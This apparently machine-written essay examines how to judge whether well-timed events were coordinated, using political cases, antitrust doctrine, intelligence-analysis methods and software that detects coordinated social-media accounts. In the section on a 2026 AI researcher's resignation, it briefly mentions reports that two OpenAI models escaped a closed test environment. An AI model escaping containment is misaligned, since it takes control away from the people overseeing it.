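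Olbermann's list also has a selection problem. It includes changes in the alert level, arrests and general warnings, and almost any embarrassment could count as the setback. If embarrassing stories about the administration came at random, at an average of one a week, the chance that at least one fell in the five days before a given warning would be 1 − e^(−5/7), or 51 percent. About 26 warnings would be expected to produce 13 matches. With two stories a week, 17 warnings would be enough.

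The sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that Bush's approval rating rose by nearly three percentage points on average after a government warning. That gives officials a plausible motive to issue warnings at convenient moments, but they would have the same motive even if every warning were sincere.

The best evidence of political pressure came from Tom Ridge, the former homeland security secretary. He said in May 2005 that other officials had sometimes been "really aggressive" about raising the alert level when his department saw little reason to. In his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, he described a discussion on 30 October 2004, three days before the presidential election and one day after a new video from Osama bin Laden. Ashcroft and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to raise the level. Ridge wrote that he wondered, "Is this about security or politics?"

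The government did not raise the alert level that weekend, so the occasion on which Ridge most suspected a political motive would not appear in a list of alerts. Ridge retreated somewhat when he promoted the book, and Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, denied that politics had played any part. To determine whether politics influenced the alerts that did go out, researchers would need the meeting notes and the intelligence that officials had on each date, and could then compare that intelligence with what officials had on days when they decided against an alert.

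### The hostages and the oath

Iran held 52 Americans hostage for 444 days and released them on 20 January 1981. The planes carrying them left Tehran within about half an hour of Ronald Reagan becoming president at noon in Washington. Jimmy Carter, who had negotiated their release, had lost the election to Reagan 77 days earlier, partly because of the hostage crisis.

Many people have suspected that Reagan's 1980 campaign made a secret deal with Iran to hold the American hostages until after the election. Gary Sick, who had dealt with Iran on Carter's National Security Council, argued in 1991 that it had. A House task force investigated and reported in January 1993 that there was "no credible evidence" that the campaign had tried to delay the hostages' release.

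The timing of the planes is weak evidence for this theory, although it made the theory famous. A deal to protect Reagan's chances needed to last only until 4 November. Had Iran then been free to release the hostages on any of the next 77 days, the chance of its choosing inauguration day would have been 1 in 77. Iran's hostility to Carter explains the hour much better. The money that Iran was waiting for had arrived by that morning, and the planes were ready, but they did not leave until Carter was out of office. That looks like deliberate one-sided timing, which needed no help from Reagan's side. (A deal that lasted until Reagan took office would explain the hour too, but the campaign had much less to gain from the extra weeks.)

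In March 2023 the *New York Times* published a first-hand account from Ben Barnes, a Texas politician. Barnes said that in the summer of 1980 he had toured the Middle East with John Connally, a former governor of Texas who hoped for a post in Reagan's cabinet. According to Barnes, Connally asked one leader after another to tell Iran to wait, because Reagan would win and offer a better deal. Barnes said Connally then reported to William Casey, who ran Reagan's campaign, at an airport in Dallas.

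Connally's papers confirm the trip, and four people told the newspaper that they had heard the story from Barnes years before, so he is unlikely to have invented it in 2023. This evidence doesn't show what Connally said in those meetings, and Barnes did not know whether anyone passed the message on to Tehran. If his account is true, somebody close to the campaign tried to delay the release, which contradicts the task force's conclusion. That still wouldn't establish coordination, which also required Iran to receive the offer and accept it.

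The task force may also have missed evidence. A 1991 White House memo, which surfaced about twenty years later, mentioned a cable that placed Casey in Madrid, where he had supposedly met Iranian representatives. Lee Hamilton, who led the task force, said nobody had shown it to him. The cable would prove only that Casey had visited the city, while Iranian records of an offer, or of a discussion about it, could settle much more.

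### Three disclosures on a Friday afternoon

Three major stories about the US presidential election broke within about an hour on 7 October 2016. At around 3:30 p.m. in Washington, US intelligence officials publicly accused Russia of directing the theft of emails from American political organisations. At 4:03, the *Washington Post* published a recording in which Donald Trump boasted of grabbing women. At about 4:32, WikiLeaks began publishing emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign.

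The half-hour between the recording and the emails attracted the most suspicion, because the emails gave reporters something else to write about. WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, had announced on 4 October that he would publish new material every week for ten weeks, so a release that week was no surprise. If it had been equally likely to come at any moment in a 60-hour working week, the chance of it falling in the 29 minutes after the recording was about 1 in 120.

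That is decent evidence against pure chance. But WikiLeaks could have had the emails ready and published them as soon as it saw the news, without hearing from anybody. It might also have been responding to the accusation against Russia, which came first. The time stamps fit both motives equally well.

A claim of coordination therefore depends on whether somebody asked WikiLeaks to publish that afternoon. The writer Jerome Corsi described such a request to investigators. He said Roger Stone, an informal adviser to Trump, had told him that the recording was coming and wanted the Podesta emails out to balance the news. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2020 report found records of two long calls between Corsi and Stone that day, at 1:42 and 2:18, before the recording became public. Stone denied Corsi's account.

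The calls fit Corsi's account, but the two men spoke on other days as well, and phone records don't show what they said or whether Corsi reached WikiLeaks. According to Robert Mueller's 2019 report, Corsi first said he was convinced that he had prompted the release and later said that maybe he had done nothing. Mueller's office investigated and found "little corroboration". The Senate committee did not establish that a request had reached Assange either.

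The evidence does not include a message to WikiLeaks sent between about two o'clock and half past four, or WikiLeaks' own record of when it chose the hour. If the record showed that Assange had set the time on Thursday, the recording would have had nothing to do with it. Without either, it is unclear whether Stone's alleged wish for a distraction led WikiLeaks to release one.

### A vaccine result after an election

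On Monday 9 November 2020, Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced that their COVID-19 vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. Americans had voted six days earlier, and news organisations had declared Joe Biden the winner on Saturday. Donald Trump, who had hoped for a vaccine before the election, accused Pfizer and the Food and Drug Administration of holding the news back.

The date alone is weak evidence. If the result was equally likely to come on any of the 30 working days from 19 October to 27 November, it had a one in six chance of coming in the first five working days after the election.

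The trial's laboratory work is more suspicious than the date. The original plan called for a first analysis once 32 volunteers had caught COVID-19. Pfizer's William Gruber told the medical news site STAT that the companies had decided in late October to drop this analysis, and that the laboratory had left samples in storage while they discussed the change with the FDA. Testing resumed on 4 November, the day after the election. By the time the laboratory caught up, there were 94 cases. If the companies had kept to the original plan, they would probably have had a result in October.

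The companies had a scientific reason to wait, because a result based on 32 cases would have been less certain and many researchers had criticised the plan to analyse the data so early. The FDA also wanted two months of safety data on at least half of the volunteers, which Pfizer did not have until the third week of November. An earlier result would have made headlines before the vote, but it would not have made the vaccine available by then.

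In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that federal prosecutors in New York were looking into a new allegation. The drug company GSK had told them about remarks by Philip Dormitzer, a scientist who had worked on the vaccine at Pfizer before joining GSK. In May 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Dormitzer and Pfizer. According to Jordan, GSK said Dormitzer had described a decision by senior Pfizer researchers to slow the testing so that it would not finish before the election. Dormitzer denied meaning this and said he and his colleagues had worked as fast as they could. Prosecutors had brought no charges by the time of Jordan's letters.

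The allegation reached the public through two intermediaries, so its value depends on what Dormitzer said. Even if accurate, it describes people inside one company choosing when to act, which is one-sided timing unless someone outside the company took part. The FDA knew about the pause, but agreeing to a stricter analysis does not amount to an agreement to avoid an election. Pfizer's internal messages from the last ten days of October should show who proposed stopping the tests and what reasons they gave. The laboratory's schedule could show whether anyone had chosen 4 November in advance.

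### A resignation with 100 million views

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 with a post on X. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Wednesday the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he was giving interviews to national publications.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that an organised ideological group had orchestrated the affair. He linked Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and has long worried about AI. Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly received money from the movement's funds. He had also reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from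 a foundation close to the movement, although Goertzel called the exact figure gossip. Goertzel added that a careers organisation in the movement had for years encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

If all this is right, it shows that Coxon had these concerns before he worked in AI, and it makes it more likely that he had contact with like-minded organisations. It doesn't show that any of them chose the date or wrote the post. Goertzel himself thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

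Such a background is also common among people who worry about AI. Suppose that 60 percent of researchers who might resign over extinction risk have similar ties, and that everyone whose resignation the movement orchestrated has them. The likelihood ratio would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so an observer who initially thought orchestration was 10 percent likely should raise that estimate only to about 16 percent.

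There is firmer evidence that Coxon planned the publicity. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, noted that he had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. He and the newspaper must have been in touch beforehand, so they may have coordinated the timing, as a source and a reporter do under an embargo. The interviews with Axios, *Wired* and *Time* are weaker evidence, since reporters will pursue anyone whose post has 100 million views. Even a publicist who arranged every interview would not necessarily have had any say in the message.

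Some people took the size of the audience as a sign of a campaign. The publication Obsolete replied that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument against the idea that somebody manufactured the whole response. It doesn't address the claim that somebody helped Coxon plan the launch, since a planned post can become popular for reasons the planners don't control.

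Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five prominent safety-related departures or mass statements from AI companies since 2023, including Coxon's. Among the earlier ones, Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. If the movement had a reliable method for making resignations famous, it would be odd for it to work so much better for Coxon, a junior researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months.

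Public opinion had changed in the meantime. By September most Americans opposed having a data centre built nearby. In July, after reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. Lichtenberg also suggested an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so a small early advantage can grow into a very large audience. A cascade needs no organiser and can spread either true or false warnings.

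When *Wired* asked Coxon why his statement had drawn attention when similar ones had not, he said his success was "basically a question of timing" and mentioned the recent escapes. His answer explains why people paid attention in September, though a suspicious reader could take it as a confession. It leaves open whether he chose September to get that attention. If he did, that would be one-sided timing.

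Coxon's finances count against the version of the theory in which the warning was an advertisement for Anthropic's technology. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he would not profit from a rise in the company's value, though he still held shares in his previous employer, OpenAI. His early departure is weaker evidence against the version in which activists planned the warning, because giving up the shares also made him more credible.

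The same dispute over AI includes a campaign with much better evidence of coordination. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to spread a political group's message about Chinese AI. According to Obsolete, she knew because the campaign had tried to recruit her. Such an offer shows who is paying and what they want people to say. Comparable evidence in Coxon's case would be a draft with someone else's instructions on it, or a message from before 8 September in which another person set the date.

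### What decided each case

The intervals ranged from minutes to months, and the shortest ones did not produce the clearest answers.

| Case | Interval | Outcome | Evidence that decided it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline put options, 2001 | One to five days before the attacks | Refuted | Trading records that identified the buyers and their reasons |
| United, the stock exchange and the *Wall Street Journal*, 2015 | A little over three hours | Refuted | A separate cause for each failure |
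| US terror warnings, 2002–2005 | Three and four days in the two examples | Unsettled | Notes of meetings, and the intelligence on days with and without alerts |
| Tehran hostages, 1981 | Minutes after the oath, 77 days after the election | Rejected by the House in 1993, in dispute again since 2023 | Iranian records of an offer and a reply |
| Recording of Trump and the Podesta emails, 2016 | 29 minutes | Not established | A request to WikiLeaks, or its own record of when it chose the hour |
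| Pfizer's vaccine result, 2020 | Six days after the election | Unsettled | Internal messages about why the laboratory stopped testing |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Post and interviews within about a day | Orchestration not established | Drafts and messages from before the post |

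## How courts and intelligence analysts judge parallel action

Since the 1930s, American judges have had to decide what matching behaviour proves when nobody can produce messages showing that it was coordinated. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. A company can normally raise its own price legally, but managers who agree on a price rise with a rival can go to prison.

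In US law, parallel conduct alone doesn't prove an agreement, because rivals with similar costs and the same customers may act alike without one. The Supreme Court worked out over several decades what else a plaintiff needs to show.

### From Texas cinemas to telephone companies

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939) concerned a letter from Interstate, a chain that ran almost all the cinemas showing new films in six Texas cities. In July 1934 the chain's manager sent it to the eight main film distributors, and each copy named all eight as recipients. He demanded that cheaper cinemas, which showed the films later, charge at least 25 cents in the evening and stop showing them in double features. Most of those cinemas charged 15 cents or less.

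The distributors imposed these terms in Dallas, Fort Worth, San Antonio and Houston, except that one had no such cinemas to supply in Houston. They all declined to do so in Austin and Galveston, and in the Rio Grande Valley, where a sister chain wanted similar terms. The government had no witness to any agreement among the distributors.

The U.S. Supreme Court inferred an agreement anyway. Each distributor knew that the others had the same letter. A distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business, but all eight could profit if they acted together. The terms were also a radical change for the industry. The distributors called only local managers to deny an agreement, not the executives who had made the decisions, and the majority treated the lack of testimony from those executives as evidence against the distributors.

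Justice Owen Roberts, writing for three dissenters, replied that each distributor had to meet its rivals' terms or lose Interstate's business. That explains well why all eight accepted Interstate's demand, since Interstate paid more than 74 percent of the licence fees in its territory, but less well why all eight rejected the same demand for Austin.

The majority added that an earlier agreement among the distributors wasn't necessary. It was enough that each joined knowing that the plan depended on the others and that they had been invited too.

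Fifteen years later the same eight distributors won *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954) in the U.S. Supreme Court. The owner of a new cinema in a Baltimore suburb had asked each of them for first-run films, and all had refused. *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a set of teaching notes, reports that they gave similar reasons. If the new cinema showed a film at the same time as one downtown, the two would compete for the same audience. If it had the film to itself, it could draw on only about a tenth of the population that a downtown cinema could.

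The jury believed the distributors. The owner argued that the judge should have ruled against them without leaving the decision to the jury, because eight knowing and identical refusals amounted to a conspiracy. The justices disagreed. They held that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but that such behaviour doesn't conclusively establish one. They did not hold that the distributors had acted independently. The appeals court had thought the evidence could support a verdict for either side.

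The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986) made it harder for plaintiffs alleging a conspiracy to reach a jury. Zenith and another American television maker accused 21 Japanese-owned companies of a plot, lasting about twenty years, to sell televisions in the United States at a loss until the American firms collapsed, then recover the losses by charging monopoly prices.

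The majority thought the alleged conspiracy made little economic sense. Each conspirator would have had to accept sure losses for an uncertain reward, and would have been tempted to let the others bear them. After two decades, Zenith and RCA still had the largest shares of the market. The Court held that plaintiffs must offer evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" of independent action, and that an implausible theory needs more persuasive evidence than a plausible one. In terms of Bayes' rule, conduct that is equally likely under conspiracy and independent action has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a claim with a low prior needs a high ratio. The majority also worried that mistaken findings of conspiracy would discourage companies from cutting prices, which competition law is supposed to encourage.

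By then the Japanese companies had already spent years handing over documents. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) dealt with what plaintiffs must allege before that process, called discovery, begins. Customers had sued four regional telephone companies that together held at least 90 percent of the local market. They alleged that the four had obstructed new competitors in similar ways and stayed out of each other's territories. One chief executive had reportedly said that entering a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but wouldn't be right, although the complaint quoted only part of his remark.

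The majority dismissed the case. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and former monopolies might well stay in their own territories and expect their neighbours to do the same. The complaint gave no time, place or person for the supposed agreement. A complaint must allege enough facts, which the judge assumes to be true, to make an agreement plausible and not merely possible, though the justices said it need not be probable.

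The majority's main practical reason was that searching several years of records at four huge companies would be so expensive that even innocent defendants might settle. The dissenters thought a judge could limit the search to whether an agreement existed. They had a point, because the best evidence of a secret agreement is usually in the defendants' files, and under this rule a plaintiff needs decent evidence before seeing those files.

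In a footnote, the majority noted that both sides agreed a conspiracy would be plausible if several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing structures at the very same time, for no other discernible reason.

### Plus factors

Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". One is an action that would hurt a firm acting alone, such as imposing Interstate's terms while rivals went on supplying films without them. On 23 June 1931, during the Depression, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds raised the price of Camel cigarettes, and its two main rivals matched the new price the same day. The three companies' combined market share fell from 90.7 percent that year to 81.4 percent the next. A jury later convicted them of conspiracy on this and much other circumstantial evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1946. The rivals could have copied Reynolds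 within hours, so the matching date is weaker evidence of conspiracy than Reynolds's willingness to raise its price when smokers could switch to cheaper brands.

Another common plus factor is an opportunity to confer, such as a trade association meeting. It is usually weak evidence, because honest competitors go to these meetings too. A sudden change of practice with no business explanation is stronger evidence, and traces of communication, such as the recorded calls between Nasdaq dealers, are often stronger still. But communication can prove a narrower agreement than the one alleged. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against 18 cardboard box manufacturers that gave each other their latest prices on request. They had agreed to exchange information, although each remained free to set its own prices.

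Courts have listed plus factors for decades without settling how much each should count. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) proposes ranking them, alone and in groups, by how strongly they indicate explicit collusion. It calls the strongest "super plus factors". These include payments between competitors for no ordinary business purpose, which a cartel may use to compensate a member that sold less than its share.

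If the starting probability is the same for each factor, ranking by the probability of collusion gives the same order as ranking by likelihood ratio. Some invented figures show how this works:

| Plus factor | Present with a cartel | Present without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms belong to the same trade association | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| All firms suddenly change how they price | 40% | 4% | 10 |
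| Unexplained payments between rivals | 20% | 0.2% | 100 |

Most cartels in this example make no such payments, so not finding them would prove little, but finding them would be excellent evidence. A checklist with one point per factor would not reflect this difference.

Kovacic and colleagues also stress how buyers react. They cite a case in which Alabama towns bought chemicals through competitive bids, and the same suppliers kept winning the same contracts year after year even as prices rose. Rivals might raise prices together without communicating, but the appeals court thought it extremely unlikely that they could also keep the same customers that way.

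The real percentages are hard to find because the known cartels are not a random sample. The ranking is therefore more useful for comparing factors than for calculating the probability of guilt in a particular case.

The law professor Christopher Leslie objects that courts often judge each piece of evidence separately. In *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021), he compares a conspiracy to a puzzle that nobody can make out one piece at a time. His summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021), refers to dozens of cases in which judges rejected the claim because they found each factor insufficient on its own.

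The arithmetic supports him. If the probability of collusion starts at 5 percent, one factor with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise it to only 21 percent, but three such factors would raise it to 87 percent if they were independent. Factors that depend on each other, such as a hotel bill and a dinner receipt from the same meeting, would add much less.

### Text messages at 20 cents

Between 2005 and 2008, the price of sending a single text message in the United States doubled from 10 to 20 cents. Customers sued AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon, which together had about 90 percent of the market. They alleged that the companies had exchanged price information at trade association meetings and had raised prices while their costs were falling steeply. They also alleged that the four had all switched at the same time from varied, complicated pricing structures to a uniform one, then raised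 the price by a third. This alleged change in pricing was very close to the example in the *Twombly* footnote.

In 2010 the federal appeals court in Chicago let the case go ahead. Kovacic and colleagues quote Judge Richard Posner's ruling that "[c]ircumstantial evidence can establish an antitrust conspiracy." Applying the same test, the Second Circuit (2010) revived a lawsuit that accused record companies of fixing the price of music downloads.

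The most damaging documents the text-messaging plaintiffs then found in discovery were emails from a T-Mobile manager, who called his company's latest price rise "colusive [sic] and opportunistic" and asked a colleague to delete the exchange. But he had no part in setting the price, and he complained that T-Mobile was following the others when it didn't have to. He could have written that even if T-Mobile was simply copying its rivals. The plaintiffs could show that executives had met at the trade association, but not that they had agreed there on this price.

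The price changes also looked less sudden when examined closely. Sprint went to 20 cents in autumn 2007, Verizon and AT&T followed in March 2008, and T-Mobile waited until the end of August. These gaps gave each company plenty of time to see what the others had done. Each also had a reason to follow, because heavy users were moving to monthly bundles, and customers who still paid per message sent so few that an extra five cents was unlikely to drive them away.

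In 2015 the same court, with Posner again writing, upheld a ruling that ended the case before trial. The two decisions are consistent because in 2010 the judges had to assume that the allegations were true, and by 2015 they could look at the evidence. People overlook this difference when they cite a court's decision to let a lawsuit proceed as proof of a conspiracy.

#### Rivals that use the same pricing software

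Companies that sell pricing software to competing landlords or hotels are in much the same position as Interstate was in 1934. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle let tenants proceed with a lawsuit against the software company Yardi and a group of landlords. He found it plausible that the landlords had accepted an invitation to supply sensitive data in return for higher rents.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a judge dismissed a case brought by Las Vegas hotel guests, partly because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over about ten years. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025, although by then the guests had dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other. The staggered dates are good evidence against a single meeting at which everyone agreed to use the software, but weaker evidence against a scheme that hotels joined one by one, knowing who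 was already in it.

Those rulings applied the existing test to new facts, but California has changed its test by statute. Since January 2026, a plaintiff suing under the state's antitrust law has had to allege a plausible conspiracy, but not facts that tend to exclude independent action.

#### Collusion without an agreement

Customers pay the same high price whether companies agreed on it or reached it by watching each other, so some scholars think the legal standard lets the more careful offenders escape. Posner himself argued in 1969, when he was a professor, that courts should treat tacit collusion as illegal. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that the law should focus more on harmful prices and less on how the firms communicated.

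The usual reply is Donald Turner's 1962 argument that interdependent pricing is not conspiracy. A judge can order companies to stop meeting, but can't sensibly order a manager to forget that rivals will respond to a price change. To enforce such an order, the court would have to decide what price the company would have charged if it had ignored its rivals, and would end up regulating prices.

I find it hard to see how a court could avoid that problem in most markets.

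Kaplow answers that fines could deter such pricing without a judge supervising it, but someone would still have to work out which prices deserved a fine.

The dispute is about what the law should punish. It doesn't affect whether anyone made an agreement, so even someone who thinks tacit collusion should be illegal has no grounds to report it as a secret deal.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

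Intelligence analysts seldom have a judge to tell them what they must prove. Richards Heuer, who warned that analysts too readily see events as centrally directed, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to keep them from settling on the first explanation that fits.

The analyst begins by listing all the reasonable explanations, preferably with colleagues who disagree. Next comes a list of the evidence, including things that should have turned up and didn't. The analyst puts the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, marking whether that item is consistent with each explanation. Here is a small version for Alder and Birch, with invented evidence:

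| Evidence | Chance | Shared calendar | One-sided timing by Birch | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both announced on Tuesday at nine | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| No industry event took place that week | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Birch changed its date just after Alder invited reporters | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
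| Alder's private emails show surprise at Birch's date | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

Evidence that fits every explanation can't help choose between them, so Heuer would set the top row aside. He also told analysts to prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it, because a false explanation can fit a great deal of evidence. Here that explanation is one-sided timing, which has no evidence against it.

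The analyst then checks how much the conclusion depends on one or two items. If Alder's managers wrote the surprised emails after someone had accused them, the bottom row loses most of its value, and coordination fits the evidence as well as one-sided timing does. The most useful next step would be to look for contact between the firms before Birch changed its date. Finally, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is and what future evidence would change the conclusion.

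The top row also shows a weakness in the method. It marks a shared launch day as "consistent" with both chance and coordination, so the table doesn't show the likelihood ratio of 40 from the earlier Bayesian example. The table also leaves out how probable each explanation was to begin with. An analyst who enters one fact in three different forms will count it three times.

#### Tests of the method

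Heuer's method has not done well in experiments. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), and it may have made judgements less consistent and accurate.

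In *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias in an Intelligence Analysis Scenario*, Whitesmith (2019) found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias. The method also did not stop people from being swayed by the order in which they received information.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, published by Paul Lehner and colleagues in 2008, the method reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis.

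Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were better at judging which information was useful but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. The average error fell by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then combined the estimates of several analysts.

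These experiments were small and used artificial problems, but they give analysts good reason not to treat a completed table as proof that they have avoided bias. The table may still be useful for explaining an argument to a colleague. For a claim about timing, collecting rough probabilities from several people working separately would probably be a better use of time.

### Saying how likely and how sure

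US intelligence agencies have a shared vocabulary for uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015 and amended in 2022, gives each expression a range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
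| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. Analysts usually rate it as high, moderate or low. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

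In January 2017, for example, three agencies judged that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence, because they differed on how well the evidence supported it.

In the earlier table, the probability that Alder and Birch coordinated, given that they launched on the same day, was 13 percent. An analyst following the directive might write, "It is very unlikely that the firms coordinated their launches. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have not seen either firm's records." A reader would then know that a few documents could change the answer.

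### How much evidence is enough

How probable coordination has to be before someone acts on it depends on what the action would cost if the suspicion were wrong. Let F be the harm from acting against innocent parties and M the harm from failing to act against guilty ones. Acting does less harm on average when the probability of guilt is greater than

F / (F + M)

If a needless inquiry does one-ninth as much harm as a missed agreement, the threshold for an inquiry is 10 percent. If a false public accusation does four times as much harm as staying silent about a real agreement, the threshold for an accusation is 80 percent. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91 percent for imposing a penalty. A 13 percent probability would justify an investigator in asking Alder and Birch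 some questions, but not a newspaper in accusing them.

Real institutions also ask for more evidence as the consequences grow, though they rarely use numbers:

| Step | Usual US standard |
|---|---|
| FBI assessment, the lowest level of inquiry | An authorised purpose, with no particular factual evidence required |
| Full FBI investigation | A factual basis that agents can state |
| Discovery in a private antitrust case | Alleged facts that make an agreement plausible |
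| Damages in a civil case | More likely than not |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Courts have never fixed a percentage for reasonable doubt. When the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982, their answers averaged about 90 percent.

The rules for publishing a claim don't fit neatly into this order. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person usually only has to show that the publisher was careless. These rules determine when a publisher has to pay damages, so an improbable claim can still be safe from a lawsuit.

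Some inquiries also take more work than others. The *Twombly* majority had in mind a search through several years of records at four enormous companies. Much weaker evidence would justify asking two software firms when they chose a launch date, and for the emails in which they chose it, because that would take a few days. A reporter who has only the matching dates can still publish them, along with the firms' answers, without alleging an agreement.

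## How software finds coordinated accounts from the timing of posts

Courts and reporters often have only a few matching dates, but researchers who study social media may have millions of time-stamped posts. They have written software that searches these posts for accounts acting together. The time stamps look the same whether the accounts belong to people following instructions or to one person who runs them all.

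*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes the general procedure that most of this software follows. The analyst first guesses what a campaign would do, such as have many accounts share the same links to make a website look popular, and then picks an action to look for and a time window.

Suppose the action is sharing a link, the window is 30 seconds, and there are five accounts, A to E. The table gives the time of each share, in seconds after the link first appeared:

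| Link | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 25 | 400 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 21 | 12 | – | 900 |
| 3 (breaking news) | 40 | 52 | 61 | 45 | 58 |
| 4 | 7 | 30 | 19 | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | 100 | 112 |

The software connects two accounts if they shared the same link within the window, and weights the connection by the number of links they matched on. A, B and C all matched on links 1 to 4, so each connection among them has a weight of 4. D and E matched on two links. Every other pair matched only on the breaking news.

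The next step removes connections that chance could explain. Suppose a null model, made by shuffling the data, gives each pair 0.5 matches on average. By the Poisson formula, a pair would match on at least two links 9 percent of the time and on at least four links 0.2 percent of the time. Because there are ten pairs, the analyst might divide the usual 5 percent limit by ten and keep only connections with a probability below 0.5 percent. Only those among A, B and C remain. Finally, the software groups accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, which here gives one group of three.

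Many versions also give less weight to popular items. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each use of an item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, each share of a link counts for 4.6 if ten accounts shared it and 1.1 if 500 did.

### Setting the thresholds

Pacheco and colleagues chose different thresholds for each of their case studies. To find accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies in step, they divided time into 30-minute blocks, ignored accounts with fewer than eight tweets, and kept the strongest 0.5 percent of connections. They chose the eight-tweet minimum because it gave the fewest false positives in samples they checked by hand. Keeping a fixed percentage of connections means that some will remain even if nobody coordinated.

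In *It takes a village to manipulate the media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues (2020) calculated the window from the data. They took the 10 percent of links that spread fastest on Facebook, measured how long each took to reach half its shares, and used the median. To count as coordinated, accounts also had to share links together within that window unusually often, above the 90th percentile. In *A workflow to detect, monitor and update lists*, Giglietto and colleagues (2023) used the same software for the 2022 Italian election, and it suggested a window of 30 seconds. They required at least 26 rapid shares, which only about one connection in 200 reached, and found 435 accounts.

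A window calculated this way changes with the topic. It was 71 seconds in *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread*, which covers posts about a doctor's claims on COVID-19. Broniatowski (2021), in *Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook*, looked for a cutoff that would suit many topics. He measured the gaps between successive shares of the same link and found one cluster of gaps averaging about 14 seconds and another averaging about 40. If both follow Poisson distributions, a gap of x seconds is equally likely under either when

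x = (39.94 − 14.15) / ln(39.94/14.15)

which is about 25 seconds, the cutoff he used. The calculation separates quick shares from slower ones, but it doesn't show that the quick ones were coordinated.

Widening the window changes which accounts are grouped together. With a window of 15 minutes, the late shares by D and E in the example would also count, and every pair would match on at least two links. An analyst who required only two matches would put all five accounts in one group. Recalculating the null model for the wider window would raise the number of matches expected by chance, so the test might still exclude D and E.

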